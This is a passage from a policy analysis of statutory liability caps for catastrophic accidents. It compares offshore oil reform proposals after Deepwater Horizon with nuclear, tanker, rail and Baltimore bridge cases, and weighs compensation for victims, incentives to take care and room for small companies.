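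In principle, then, the parent could have let the subsidiary fail and fought any attempt to reach its other assets. But it had other American businesses and the White House was demanding $20 billion, so the legal separation gave it little practical protection. A foreign company with one American well and no other business in the country might have let its subsidiary fail. Shavell lists extending liability to parent companies among the remedies for the judgment-proof problem, and doing so would have made the victims of Macondo less dependent on political pressure.

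### What a small operator would have paid

Suppose a small company with $500 million in assets had drilled the same well. It had a $300 million well-control policy and a $500 million liability policy, and it owned the whole well, so its insurers would not have reduced the limits. It could have paid at most $1.3 billion. BP's clean-up cost $14.3 billion, and the damages that the cap would have limited came to about $34.1 billion. The small company could have paid less than 3% of the total.

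The cap would not have changed how much the company paid. It would have owed $14.4 billion with the cap and $48.4 billion without it, but in either case it would have gone bankrupt after paying at most $1.3 billion. After a spill that large, a company's assets and insurance limit what it can pay, with or without a statutory cap.

The cap matters to a small company after a medium-sized spill. Suppose the clean-up costs $300 million and the damages are $600 million. The company could pay for everything, with $800 million from its insurers and $100 million of its own money. If the cap holds, it pays the same for the clean-up but only $75 million in damages, all covered by its liability insurer. Claimants lose $525 million, unless the trust fund pays them. Of that, the liability insurer saves $425 million and the company saves $100 million. Competition might pass some of the insurer's saving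 on to operators through lower premiums, but the cap would still prevent available money from being used to pay claims.

If a small operator can't pay for the harm it causes, joint and several liability lets claimants collect everything from a large company that shares the lease. A cap weakens this protection because it also applies to the partner. BP's partner Anadarko relied on its cap in court even though BP was paying claims. If BP had been unable to pay, claimants would have needed Anadarko's money far more.

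### Whether the industry would survive

King expected a higher cap to drive out some small operators. Government economists thought fewer companies would bid for leases and that bids would be lower. Production in shallow water, where small companies were most active, might fall sharply if a new limit applied to existing leases. In deep water, where large companies already dominated, the main effect might be on sales of older wells, since they often sell these to smaller companies as production declines.

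The realistic danger was a less competitive industry, with some wells abandoned early. This would matter because offshore wells supplied 27% of US crude oil in 2009 and the government earned royalties from them. But small companies had already been leaving the Gulf after the 2005 hurricanes raised their costs, so it would be hard to attribute later departures to liability alone.

Some departures would also be desirable. If a company would drill a well only because other people will bear most of the cost of a blowout, the well may not be worth drilling. Yet a rule that admitted only companies able to pay for the worst case would go too far. In one of Shavell's examples, a chemical plant could cause several million dollars of harm, but its expected losses are only about $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude owners who would willingly have paid the $100,000. *Minimum asset requirements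 and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) repeats the warning that such requirements may exclude companies that ought to operate.

A cap avoids that mistake by letting companies into the industry without charging them for the risk, but governments have other ways to keep a valuable industry going. King suggested compulsory pools, to which operators would contribute in proportion to their drilling, as nuclear operators do in a different form. He also mentioned catastrophe bonds and similar arrangements, in which investors put up money that they lose if a disaster happens. This money is expensive, since investors in some of these arrangements after Hurricane Katrina typically earned 20% to 30% or more.

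The state could also cover the highest losses itself and charge operators a premium, because taxpayers can spread a $10 billion loss more easily than an insurer or a town of fishermen can. This is a good argument for a public backstop, but a cap without one leaves the loss with the fishermen. If the public wants to subsidize offshore oil by setting the premium too low, the subsidy at least appears in a budget.

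### Pricing a cap that a court may lift

The insurability argument depends on knowing the maximum loss in advance, but under the Oil Pollution Act nobody knows it until a court has ruled on the exceptions to the cap.

Suppose a blowout causes $2 billion in damages and there is a 20% chance that the $75 million cap will hold. The operator's expected liability for damages is $1,615 million, only 19% less than with no cap, and the most it can owe is still $2 billion. An insurer without a policy limit would have to hold enough money to pay the full $2 billion, so a cap like this does little to give insurers the known maximum loss they say they need. A policy limit sets that maximum whether or not there is a cap.

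Insurers routinely price legal uncertainty. Every policy against negligence claims depends on what a court will later consider careless, and insurers can learn from thousands of earlier cases. They had almost no such cases for deepwater blowouts. An underwriter in 2010 would have had to guess how a judge would interpret the cementing rule, which Judge Barbier interpreted one way in 2012 and the opposite way in 2014.

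A cap that applies only to careful companies rewards care, which a simpler, unconditional cap would not. In the table above, suppose the $75 million cap applies only to a company that spends $6 million on safety. The company with $300 million can spend $6 million on safety and expect $0.75 million in liability, for an expected total of $6.75 million. Its best alternative, spending $2 million without the cap, has an expected total of $8 million. So it spends the $6 million, three times as much as it would with no cap. Shavell finds the same advantage in the negligence rule, which frees a careful company from liability and so can motivate companies to take care even if they couldn't pay for all the harm.

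Making a liability cap conditional on safety works only if the company knows beforehand what it has to do to keep the cap. If the rule is that any oil escaping through failed cement lifts the cap, the company learns whether it complied only when the well blows out. A detailed list of required tests and equipment would be easier to follow and to insure, but regulators would have to think of the right items to include. In April 2010, federal rules didn't explicitly require the pressure test that BP and Transocean misread.

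## Attempts to raise or replace the cap after 2010

After the spill, Congress considered raising the $75 million cap on an offshore operator's damages to $10 billion or removing it, but did neither. By 2026 the cap had risen to $167.8 million, entirely through adjustment for inflation.

### The 2010 bills and the small-company objection

Senators proposed both changes in 2010, and in July the House passed a bill that would have removed the cap. None of these bills became law.

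Opponents of a higher cap objected that only the largest companies could afford to drill under it. That could happen if higher liability made insurance too expensive, or if the government also made companies prove that they could pay. But a higher cap on its own might have the opposite effect. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2011) point out in *Deterring and Compensating Oil-Spill Catastrophes* that removing the cap could draw financially weak companies into the industry, because a company can't pay more in damages than it has.

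Suppose two companies want the same lease, and the well has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a blowout that causes $5 billion in damages. One company has $5 billion and the other has $200 million. Under a $75 million cap, each expects to pay $75,000 a year in damages. Under a $10 billion cap, the rich company expects to pay $5 million a year and the poor one only $200,000, so the poor one can bid more for the lease.

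Viscusi and Zeckhauser therefore want any increase in liability to come with a strict test of whether a company can pay. They accept that the test would exclude many small businesses, and concede in a footnote that a stricter test leaves fewer companies in the industry, which reduces competition and efficiency. But they see "no sound rationale" for letting companies threaten catastrophic harm that nobody will put right. Shavell's example of the chemical plant shows that this position goes too far as a general rule.

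The small-company objection is the best-documented reason the bills failed. Viscusi and Zeckhauser report that it created political opposition to raising the cap. BP's promise to pay probably also made the bills less urgent, because people on the Gulf coast were already getting money that the cap would have denied them.

By January 2011 Congress had become more Republican and more hostile to regulation. Bob Graham, a former senator who co-chaired the presidential commission on the spill, still hoped it would act. ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions* quotes his argument that such action would be "government regulating land that it owns". A landowner can refuse to lease to a company that couldn't pay for a catastrophe it caused, even if the landowner doesn't want to regulate business in general.

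Congress raised the trust fund's spending ceilings in 2022 but left the operators' cap alone, so any extra compensation comes first from a tax on all oil. Viscusi and Zeckhauser thought reform would be easier in a quiet period, before an accident gave everyone a position to defend, but the record of the following 15 years doesn't support that view.

### Inflation adjustments

The Act requires inflation adjustments every three years, but the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, part of the Interior Department, did not make the first one for offshore facilities until 24 years after the Act passed.

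| In force from | Cap on damages | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| August 1990 | $75 million | – |
| January 2015 | $133.65 million | 78.2% |
| February 2018 | $137.66 million | 3.0% |
| May 2023 | $167.81 million | 21.9% |

The bureau raises the cap in line with consumer prices, but only if prices have risen by at least 3%. They had risen barely enough to allow the 2018 increase. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management's *Published Rules*, which runs to May 2026, lists no adjustment after 2023, although another review was due in spring 2026. In April 2026 the Interior Department announced that it would merge the bureau into a new Marine Minerals Administration, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces New Agency Unifying BOEM and BSEE* (2026).

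The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management can't raise the cap further on its own because Congress wrote the $75 million into the statute and let the executive change it only for inflation. The bureau said in the Federal Register (2014) that the limit was "already potentially too low", but in *Oil Spill Financial Responsibility Adjustment of the Limit of Liability* (2023) it wrote that it had "no discretion" over the amount.

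The 2014 adjustment drew 16 distinct comments, and none opposed it. ConocoPhillips supported the increase, and two trade associations representing offshore companies took no position. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, wanted a limit of $20 billion to $50 billion. The bureau also asked whether premiums would rise for the insurance that operators use as proof of funds, and received no comments on that question. The lack of comments is only weak evidence that insurers were untroubled, because the adjustment didn't change the amount operators had to show.

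Adjusted for inflation, the 2023 cap is worth about as much as $75 million was in 1990, so it is still far too small for a spill like Macondo. Private claimants had received $1.877 billion by October 2010, about 11 times the current cap. By August 2011 BP's claims fund had paid $5 billion, about 30 times the cap. BP eventually spent $34.1 billion on the kinds of damages the cap limits, and the current cap is about half of 1% of that. These comparisons understate the gap because prices have risen since 2010.

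In May 2023 the adjustments raised the cap above $150 million, which is still the most that the Act lets the government require an offshore operator to prove it can pay. Even an operator that meets the highest requirement therefore hasn't shown that it can pay damages up to the cap, let alone the clean-up.

### Who would pay under the alternatives

The main proposals differ in who pays for damages at each stage:

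| Arrangement | Who pays first | Where that payment ends | Who pays beyond that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current law | The operator | $167.8 million | The trust fund, then victims |
| Higher or variable cap | The operator | The new cap, or the operator's assets and insurance if they are smaller | The trust fund, then victims |
| No cap | The operator | Its assets and insurance | The trust fund, then victims |
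| Higher proof of funds | The operator or its guarantor | At least the amount proved, if the cap is as high | The operator's other assets up to any cap, then the trust fund and victims |
| Shared industry fund | The operator and its insurers, up to about $1 billion | The shared fund's limit | The trust fund or victims, unless the operator still owes the rest |
| Two-tier scheme | The operator | $20 billion | A federal fund that taxes operators for the risk, then taxpayers or victims |

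The trust fund can spend at most $1.5 billion on one spill. Under current law, it can reimburse an operator that has paid more than its liability limit, according to the Federal Register notice. An operator can therefore pay claimants promptly and argue about its liability cap afterward, but any reimbursement counts toward the fund's $1.5 billion ceiling.

A good liability system would compensate victims, give operators a reason to be careful, and allow smaller companies to drill. These aims conflict, mainly because a small company can't pay for a large spill.

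### A higher cap, or one that varies with risk

The presidential commission reported in January 2011. The Los Angeles Times' *Oil spill panel calls for sweeping changes* (2011) said it sought a "lifting" of the cap, which could mean raising or abolishing it. The commission seems to have meant raising it. Sharpless (2011), in *What the Oil Spill Commission Missed*, complained on behalf of the conservation group Oceana that the commission had declined to recommend removing the cap. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Gulf oil spill report warning*, the commission didn't name a new figure, but Graham suggested a cap that varied with each well's actual risk.

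Any single cap suits some wells badly. A $10 billion cap has little effect on an old shallow-water well that could never cause that much damage, but it may still alarm the insurers of the small company that owns it. Canada has also kept a cap for offshore operators but set it higher than the American one.

A variable cap could be $200 million for an old well and $20 billion for a high-pressure well in deep water. It would make it easier for small companies to operate in shallow water, and it would give the operators of the most dangerous wells more reason to be careful, provided they had enough money to pay the damages.

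Identifying the riskier wells is difficult. BP knew that Macondo was one of its riskier deepwater wells, but it would have had a reason to rate the well lower if a higher risk rating had meant a higher liability cap. Regulators could instead use water depth, pressure and the largest possible spill, which are harder to misstate than a company's own risk rating, but these measures would not detect a badly maintained blowout preventer.

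A higher cap helps victims only if the operator can pay, and a small company could not pay for a spill as large as Macondo.

### Higher proof of financial responsibility

Making operators prove that they can pay is the most direct remedy. It ensures that the money exists before drilling starts, though it doesn't change who owes it. Resources for the Future, an environmental economics research institute, recommended raising the cap to match the risk of deepwater drilling, along with the amount operators must prove they can pay. Without the higher cap, an operator could prove that it had $10 billion and still owe only $167.8 million in damages.

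The institute also wanted operators to buy third-party insurance so that someone outside the company would check its safety. BP's arrangement with its own insurer provided no such check. But outside insurers could cover only a small part of the cost of a spill like Macondo, so operators would have to meet a large requirement mostly with their own assets or guarantees from their partners.

This is why the proposal would provide good compensation but leave little room for smaller companies. Viscusi and Zeckhauser suggest $20 billion for deepwater drilling in the Gulf, the size of the fund BP set up in 2010. For comparison, they give Halliburton's 2010 revenue as $18 billion and Transocean's 2009 revenue as $11.6 billion. Even these large companies, neither of which was the operator at Macondo, took in less than $20 billion in those years.

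The requirement's effect on care depends on how the operator meets it. An operator that uses its own assets has a lot to lose from a blowout, but if it buys insurance, Shavell's warning about compulsory cover applies.

The same objection about small companies continues to influence a related rule. In 2024 the Interior Department told offshore companies to set aside about $6.9 billion toward the cost of dismantling old wells and platforms. In March 2026 it proposed reversing most of this, on the ground that small businesses would have borne about $6 billion of the total, according to Offshore's *US Interior Department announces ‘rollback’ of supplemental financial assurance rule* (2026). Requiring security is much easier to justify for dismantling than for a blowout, because every platform eventually has to be dismantled and engineers can estimate the cost. If the government won't require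 it even for dismantling, it is unlikely to require $20 billion in security against an improbable blowout.

### A shared industry fund

The commission suggested a mutual insurance pool for small companies, an idea King had also raised. Members would pay premiums, and the pool would pay the damages when one of them had a spill.

The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Oil Spill Liability* proposes that private insurance cover ordinary liability and a voluntary pool cover claims above $1 billion. An independent, industry-funded board would set and enforce safety standards.

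Suppose 100 operators join a pool that covers damages between $1 billion and $10 billion. One member causes $6 billion in damages. The member and its insurers pay the first $1 billion, and the pool pays the other $5 billion. If the pool collects this afterward in equal shares, each member owes $50 million. A small company can far more easily pay $50 million, perhaps over several years, than prove that it has $6 billion.

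The pool would therefore compensate victims well and leave room for small companies, but it would weaken the incentive to take care. In the example, the member that caused the spill pays only $50 million of the last $5 billion, and careful companies pay most of the rest. A Daily Signal article promoting Heritage's plan quotes the commission's own warning that a pool might undercut the incentive to improve safety. Members would still have a reason to watch each other, and the safety board would give them a way to do it. Premiums based on each member's risk, which Resources for the Future recommends, would also help if the pool could measure that risk.

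Making the pool voluntary is a mistake. Companies that run high risks or can't pay for a spill themselves have the most to gain from joining. A company like BP, which bought almost no outside insurance, would have little reason to join, and without the largest operators the pool would be small. Compulsory membership solves this problem, although large companies would then support their smaller competitors.

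### The two-tier scheme

Viscusi and Zeckhauser propose a two-tier system. In the first tier, the company that holds the lease is strictly liable for the harm from a spill and must show in advance that it can pay $20 billion. In the second, it pays an annual tax equal to the losses it can be expected to cause beyond what it could pay.

In an illustrative example of the proposed tax, regulators estimate that a well has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing losses above $20 billion, and that such losses would average $50 billion. The average excess would be $30 billion, so the operator would pay a thousandth of that, $30 million a year, into a federal fund. Delays at Macondo cost BP about $1 million a day, so the annual tax would equal the cost of about a month of delay.

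Their average of $50 billion was close to BP's actual costs of about $48.4 billion for clean-up and the kinds of damages subject to the cap. If a company with exactly $20 billion had caused that spill, it would have covered about 41% of these costs and left $28.4 billion to the federal fund.

The proposal is harder to apply to a richer company, because the article says both that damages should have no cap and that a company should be liable up to the financial capacity it has demonstrated. If BP demonstrated a capacity of $20 billion, it is unclear whether it would owe the other $28.4 billion. The most sensible reading is that each company pays for whatever it can afford and is taxed only on the rest. Otherwise a company as rich as BP would either escape most of the cost or pay for the same risk twice.

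Whether the tax makes operators more careful depends on how regulators calculate it. The table uses the earlier example of a company with $300 million whose blowout would cause $1,000 million of harm. It shows the company's safety spending, expected liability and tax in millions of dollars a year, with its cheapest choice in bold.

| Safety spending | Annual chance of a blowout | No tax | Flat tax of $14 million | Tax that follows the risk |
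|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 12 | 26 | 40 |
| 2 | 2% | **8** | **22** | 22 |
| 6 | 1% | 9 | 23 | **16** |

The flat tax doesn't change what the company spends on safety, because the company pays the same $14 million however careful it is. The tax might still stop the company from drilling a well whose profits don't cover the risk. If the tax falls as the well gets safer, the company spends $6 million on safety, as it would if it could pay for all the harm.

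Regulators therefore have to estimate how likely a disaster is at a particular well and how much the operator's precautions reduce that chance. But one of Viscusi and Zeckhauser's main reasons for relying on liability is that the government lacks this kind of expertise and probably can't afford to hire it. The scheme's main weakness is that its second tier depends on this expertise, whereas the first only requires a court to add up the losses after a spill.

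Other parts of the plan would reduce what victims receive. It would cover only direct losses, so a hotel could claim for canceled bookings but its laundry supplier could not. It would also abolish punitive damages and joint and several liability. Claimants could no longer pursue a partner such as Anadarko, although the operator could count money its partners promised toward the $20 billion.

The federal fund would also need time to grow. If 100 wells each paid $30 million a year, the fund would take ten years to collect $30 billion. The same figures imply about one disaster every ten years. If one happened in the second year, the government would have to lend the fund most of the money or leave victims unpaid.

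A $20 billion requirement would exclude almost every small company, but Viscusi and Zeckhauser would let regulators vary the amount with the nature and location of the well. If the first tier were $1 billion and the only serious risk were the same 1 in 1,000 chance of a $50 billion loss, the tax would be $49 million a year instead of $30 million. A company that could never prove it had $20 billion might be able to pay the extra $19 million a year from a productive well. The lower the first tier, though, the more a company's incentive to be careful depends on the regulators' estimate of the risk.

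## What happened to liability limits in other disasters

US nuclear power already has a shared industry fund like the ones proposed for offshore oil, but no accident has been large enough to draw on it. Other industries have had losses many times their liability limits. In most of the best-known cases, as in BP's, the legal limit did not determine how much victims received. BP was less typical in that it could pay for almost everything itself.

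### The layers of the Price-Anderson Act

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, after private companies said they wouldn't develop nuclear power without protection from liability. Insurers would cover no more than $60 million per plant, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Judges as Statesmen* (1978). A government report estimated in 1957 that the worst accident at a fairly small reactor could kill 3,400 people immediately and cause $7 billion in property damage. Under the Act, the federal government would pay claims above a plant's insurance until the total reached $560 million, or 8% of the estimated property damage. Neither the company nor the government owed anything above that limit.

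In 1975 Congress shifted most of the government's share to the industry. The table compares the layers Chief Justice Warren Burger described in a 1978 Supreme Court opinion with the current layers, as given in the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

| Who pays for harm to the public | 1978 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The plant's private insurers | $140 million | $500 million |
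| The owners of all large reactors | $315 million | $15.8 billion |
| The federal government | $105 million | – |
| **Cap** | **$560 million** | **$16.3 billion** |

Reactor owners pay for their layer of coverage only after an accident. Suppose an accident causes $6 billion of harm. The plant's insurers pay the first $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors in the scheme split the other $5.5 billion, at about $58 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors would owe about $580 million, even if the accident happened at another company's plant. The most a company could owe is $158 million per reactor, plus a 5% surcharge.

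As in an oil industry pool, sharing losses weakens each nuclear plant owner's incentive to be careful but encourages owners to watch each other. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), which proposes a similar scheme for AI, describes an industry body that inspects nuclear plants and shares good practice. When one utility ignored its warnings, the body took them to the company's board and the regulator, which led to the removal of the utility's top executives.

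The money could arrive slowly because federal regulations (eCFR) limit each reactor's payments to about $24.7 million per accident per year. Collecting the full $158 million would take more than six years. The total also depends on how many reactors are in the scheme. If 20 closed, the cap would fall by about $3.3 billion, though the remaining plants would be no safer. A serious accident could itself cause closures. Japan shut down all its reactors after Fukushima, and a similar shutdown in the United States would leave owners with large bills and much less revenue.

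The rules are much weaker for reactors below 100 megawatts. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a plant with six 77-megawatt reactors, which would need a single insurance policy of at most $74 million. The federal government would pay claims above that, up to a total of $560 million, the same dollar amount as the 1957 cap.

### What the nuclear scheme shows about insurability

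The nuclear industry's history is better evidence for the insurability argument than anything in offshore oil. Companies refused to enter a new industry, Congress capped their liability, and they then built reactors. But Congress gave them a federal guarantee along with the cap, so this history doesn't show that they needed the cap. Some of them might have built reactors with a $500 million guarantee and no cap.

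Congress hoped the limit would be necessary for only ten years, but it has extended the scheme five times, most recently to the end of 2065. The industry still considers the limit essential for new reactors. Private insurance still falls short of the risk, and it has shrunk in real terms. Consumer prices have risen roughly elevenfold since 1957, so the $60 million that insurers offered then is worth more than the $500 million they offer now.

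The existing cover is cheap, however. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average annual premium for a single-reactor site at about $1.1 million in 2025. At that price, an insurer that paid the full $500 million once every 450 years would roughly break even, ignoring its other costs and investment income. Insurers evidently think a large claim is unlikely, but they still won't cover more than a small part of the possible damage.

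### The Supreme Court's defense of the nuclear cap

Two organizations and 40 people who lived near planned reactors in North and South Carolina challenged the cap in court. In 1977 a district judge ruled it unconstitutional. He found a real probability of an accident that would cost more than $560 million, according to a summary in the Environmental Law Reporter. The Supreme Court reversed him in June 1978, in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group*.

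The district judge had objected that the $560 million limit bore no rational relation to the possible losses. Burger replied that any figure would be arbitrary, because nobody could know how bad an accident might be. He considered a loss above the limit extremely unlikely and pointed out that Congress had promised to act if one occurred.

The judge had also said that the cap encouraged companies to be irresponsible. Burger answered that the cap didn't change the licensing process, and that a nuclear accident might bankrupt the utility anyway. The bankruptcy argument is fair for precautions that protect the utility's own plant, which may be its most valuable asset, but weaker for those that mainly protect the neighbors. With its liability capped, a utility that already expects to lose its plant in a meltdown has little more to lose if the radiation spreads further.

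The last dispute was over whether the public got anything in return for giving up its right to sue for the full loss. Burger thought it did, because reactor owners had to waive most of their defenses after a major accident and claimants could count on a $560 million fund. Without the Act, claimants might have sued a utility that soon ran out of money.

Burger compared the cap with what a bankrupt utility could pay, and by that measure the Act helped victims. But the help comes from the fund, and Congress could have required the fund and still left a rich utility liable for losses above it.

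The Court also accepted that companies wouldn't have built the plants without the cap. Most of the evidence came from industry executives, who had told Congress this in the 1950s and again in 1975. The people challenging the Act relied on the industry's argument because they could sue only if the Act had caused the plants near their homes to be built.

Congress's promise matters most to victims if losses exceed the cap. In 1978 the Act said Congress would "take whatever action is deemed necessary and appropriate" to protect the public. The Environmental Law Reporter observed that this wording didn't specify how much Congress would pay or how firmly it was committed. Later wording is more generous. *Senate Report 109-99* describes a duty to provide "full and prompt compensation to the public". But the Act doesn't say where the money would come from, and one Congress can't force a later one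 to vote for it.

This is a state backstop, a government commitment to pay losses beyond what the company and its insurers cover. Victims would have a strong political claim to the money, but the amount would be uncertain.

### Three Mile Island

In March 1979, nine months after the ruling, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurance money was available by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. Adjusters gave evacuated families cash for living expenses and asked them to return what they didn't spend, and families sent back several thousand dollars. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over economic losses.

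Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and litigation costs after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. That was about half of the $140 million in the first layer of coverage and 13% of the liability cap. No other US reactor accident has cost more, so the other reactor owners have never had to contribute.

The accident shows that insurers can pay quickly when nobody has to prove fault and the money is already available, but it doesn't test the cap. Despite the quick payments, the remaining claims led to a long dispute, and the last of the litigation ended only in 2003.

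The $71 million also leaves out the cost of cleaning up the plant itself, which the Price-Anderson Act doesn't cover. After the accident, regulators worried that some owners couldn't pay for such a clean-up. They now require at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site.

### Fukushima and unlimited liability

Japan doesn't cap a nuclear operator's liability. When a tsunami led to meltdowns at three reactors at Fukushima in March 2011, their owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), therefore faced unlimited liability. TEPCO had been required to hold only 120 billion yen in financial security for the site, or about $1.5 billion at the time. The Congressional Research Service, citing media reports, puts the damages to the public at more than $90 billion.

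Japanese law frees a nuclear operator from liability for an accident caused by an exceptionally grave natural disaster. The earthquake behind the tsunami was the strongest ever recorded in Japan, but the government took the view that the exemption didn't apply to TEPCO.

TEPCO couldn't have paid such sums itself. The government created a public body in 2011 to fund the company's compensation payments, and took control of the company in 2012. TEPCO and other nuclear operators repay the support over many years.

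The Japanese public still had to pay even though TEPCO's liability was unlimited. But because TEPCO owed the whole amount, the government could treat its support as money the company would repay from future earnings. If TEPCO's liability had been capped at $10 billion, the government would have had no such claim for costs above that amount.

The rescue also protected TEPCO's lenders, who might have lost much of their money in a bankruptcy. Lenders who expect a rescue have less reason to ask how safely a company runs its reactors. The expectation of a state rescue can therefore weaken the incentive to be careful even where the law sets no cap on liability.

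The Congressional Research Service calculates that a similar accident in the United States would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion, which would leave Congress to decide what to do about at least $42 billion in losses. This limit counts the releases from the three reactors as three separate incidents. A company would then owe almost $500 million for each of its reactors in the scheme, or nearly $5 billion if it had ten. If a court decided that the releases were a single incident because one tsunami caused them, the limit would be only $16.3 billion, and more than four-fifths of the loss would be above it.

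### Tanker spills under the international treaties

Most countries outside the United States handle tanker spills under two treaties. The shipowner is strictly liable up to a limit based on the ship's size, and must carry insurance for that amount. An international fund, financed by companies that receive oil by sea, then pays further claims up to a fixed total.

The tanker Prestige broke up off northwestern Spain in November 2002 and spilled tens of thousands of tons of heavy fuel oil. The owner's liability limit was about €23 million, and the combined limit for the owner and the fund was about €172 million. The Spanish government compensated many claimants itself and then tried to recover the money.

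A Spanish court acquitted the ship's captain of environmental crimes in 2013, but Spain's Supreme Court convicted him in 2016. It also found the owner reckless, which lifts the treaty limit, and held the ship's insurer liable up to the $1 billion limit of its policy. Spanish courts later set compensation at around €1.6 billion, more than nine times the treaty total.

Lifting the liability limit in the Prestige case has so far left Spain with a very large unpaid judgment. The ship belonged to a company with few other assets. Its London insurer argued that the policy only required it to reimburse what the owner had already paid, and the owner had not paid. In 2023 the High Court in London refused to enforce the Spanish judgment against the insurer.

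In a less famous spill, the liability limit held. In December 2007, a crane barge operated by Samsung Heavy Industries broke loose off South Korea and hit an anchored tanker, the Hebei Spirit. The courts allowed Samsung to limit its liability to about 5.6 billion won, or roughly $5 million. They eventually accepted more than 400 billion won in losses, but the tanker's owner and the international fund together owed at most about 320 billion. The South Korean government paid the difference.

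Even there, after years of protests, Samsung agreed in 2013 to provide about 360 billion won for the affected region, more than its limit required. This resembles BP's waiver, except that Samsung had already won in court and so knew exactly what it was giving up.

### Lac-Mégantic

In July 2013 an unattended train carrying crude oil rolled downhill into Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and derailed. The explosions and fire killed 47 people and destroyed much of the town center. The Montreal, Maine and Atlantic Railway was a small company whose liability insurance covered only a fraction of the losses. It filed for bankruptcy that August.

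As with the imaginary small oil company drilling BP's well, the railway's assets and insurance set the real limit.

Most of the compensation came from other companies. About two dozen businesses connected with the oil, the tank cars or the train contributed more than C$400 million to a settlement fund. In return, the bankruptcy courts released them from further claims over the disaster. Like a cap, the releases limited each company's liability to a known amount, but the companies had to offer enough money for the creditors to accept the deal. Public money also went toward the clean-up and rebuilding.

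Canada then introduced a cap. A 2015 law makes railways that carry crude oil strictly liable up to the amount of insurance they must hold, which can reach C$1 billion depending on how much they carry. The cap does not apply if the railway was reckless. Companies that ship the oil pay a levy into a fund that covers losses above the cap.

This cap is much easier to defend than the Oil Pollution Act's. The railway must carry insurance for everything it can owe, a fund provides further compensation, and the cap rises with the quantity of dangerous cargo. Victims of an accident involving a small railway lose little because of the cap, since the railway could have paid little beyond its insurance anyway. But the cap does protect a large railway whose assets far exceed its compulsory insurance.

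### The Dali and the Baltimore bridge

On 26 March 2024 the container ship Dali lost power near Baltimore and hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed, killing six construction workers, and the wreckage blocked the port. The ship's owner, Grace Ocean, and its manager, Synergy Marine, invoked the 1851 shipowners' law that Transocean had also tried to use. They asked to limit their liability to about $44 million, according to The Daily Record's *Key Bridge collapse* (2026). Rebuilding the bridge will cost between $4.3 billion and $5.2 billion, so the limit they requested was about 1% of the cost of the new bridge alone.

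The companies then settled most of the claims before a court ruled on the limit. They agreed to pay $2.25 billion to Maryland, about 51 times the limit they had asked for, and $100 million to the federal government. They also settled with the workers' families and injured survivors. Only 11 of the original 54 claims remained when Judge James Bredar postponed the trial on 1 June 2026, according to The Maritime Executive's *Dali Civil Trial Delayed to Consider Legal Issue After Most Claims Settle* (2026).

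The companies had good reason to fear losing the limit, which doesn't protect an owner who knew about the fault. Prosecutors say the Dali used the wrong kind of pump to supply fuel to two of its generators, and that this pump couldn't restart by itself after a blackout. CBS News' *Judge dismisses Dali owner's lawsuit against shipbuilder over Key Bridge collapse* reports their claim that the ship would have regained power in time with the proper pumps. They have charged Synergy and one of its superintendents, who both pleaded not guilty. If the managers on shore knew about the pump, the companies would find it very hard to keep the limit.

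A liability limit can reduce what a company pays even if no court ever applies it, so the 1851 law may still have made a difference. Suppose Maryland could have won $5 billion without the limit and almost nothing with it. If both sides thought the limit had a 55% chance of holding, $2.25 billion would have been a fair settlement. But the companies may have received a discount for other reasons, such as the time and cost of a trial.

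Shipowners' mutual insurers pool their largest claims and buy reinsurance together, so a ship can have cover far above its legal limit. In the settled case, as with offshore oil before 2010, the cover insurers offered had little to do with the size of the cap.

The workers and businesses that depended on the port did much worse than Maryland. On 25 August 2026 Bredar dismissed most of the remaining claims for economic losses, as The Maritime Executive's *Judge Dismisses Most of Remaining Dali Civil Damage Claims* describes. The losing claimants included longshoremen without work, a sugar refiner and a shipping line whose vessels couldn't reach their berth.

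Bredar relied on *Robins Dry Dock*, a Supreme Court case from 1927. A dry dock had damaged a ship's propeller, which kept the ship out of service for two weeks. The Court refused to make the dock pay for the profits lost by the people chartering the ship. In maritime negligence cases, claimants generally can't recover economic losses unless the accident also damaged their property. Baltimore could therefore continue its claim for a damaged water main under the river, but not its claims over the loss of the bridge. Baltimore County could claim for debris on its shoreline, and some cargo owners could continue their claims.

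Robins limits which losses count but sets no maximum sum, so it isn't a liability cap. But it stopped a large group of claims without a trial over fault, which the 1851 cap had failed to do. An insurer can also predict its effect better, because it doesn't depend on what the shipowner knew. The drawback is that some victims receive full compensation and others nothing, depending on what they owned.

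If leaking oil had closed the port instead, the same longshoremen could have claimed their lost wages under the Oil Pollution Act, up to the Act's liability limit for ships.

Whether the 1851 limit applies to the few surviving claims remained undecided. Lawyers for the city and county have argued that a criminal conviction would prove that the companies can't use it. The criminal trial is scheduled for October 2027, more than three years after the bridge fell, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Court Says Dali Lawsuit Against Hyundai Should Be Heard Elsewhere*.

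### Comparing the cases

The amounts in the table are rounded. The loss figures are a mix of court awards, settlements and estimates.

| Disaster | Limit | Loss or payments | What happened to the limit | Who paid above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | $75 million for damages | $34.1 billion for damages | Waived by BP | BP, with tax relief |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | $560 million | $71 million | Never reached | Nobody needed to |
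| Fukushima, 2011 | None | More than $90 billion | – | The Japanese state supplied money that TEPCO and other operators repay |
| Prestige, 2002 | €172 million, including the fund | €1.6 billion awarded | Lifted by Spanish courts | Mainly the Spanish state |
| Hebei Spirit, 2007 | 5.6 billion won for Samsung; 320 billion for the tanker and fund | More than 400 billion won | Held | The South Korean state; Samsung also gave money to the region |
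| Lac-Mégantic, 2013 | No cap relied on | More than C$400 million in settlements | The railway went bankrupt | Other companies and governments |
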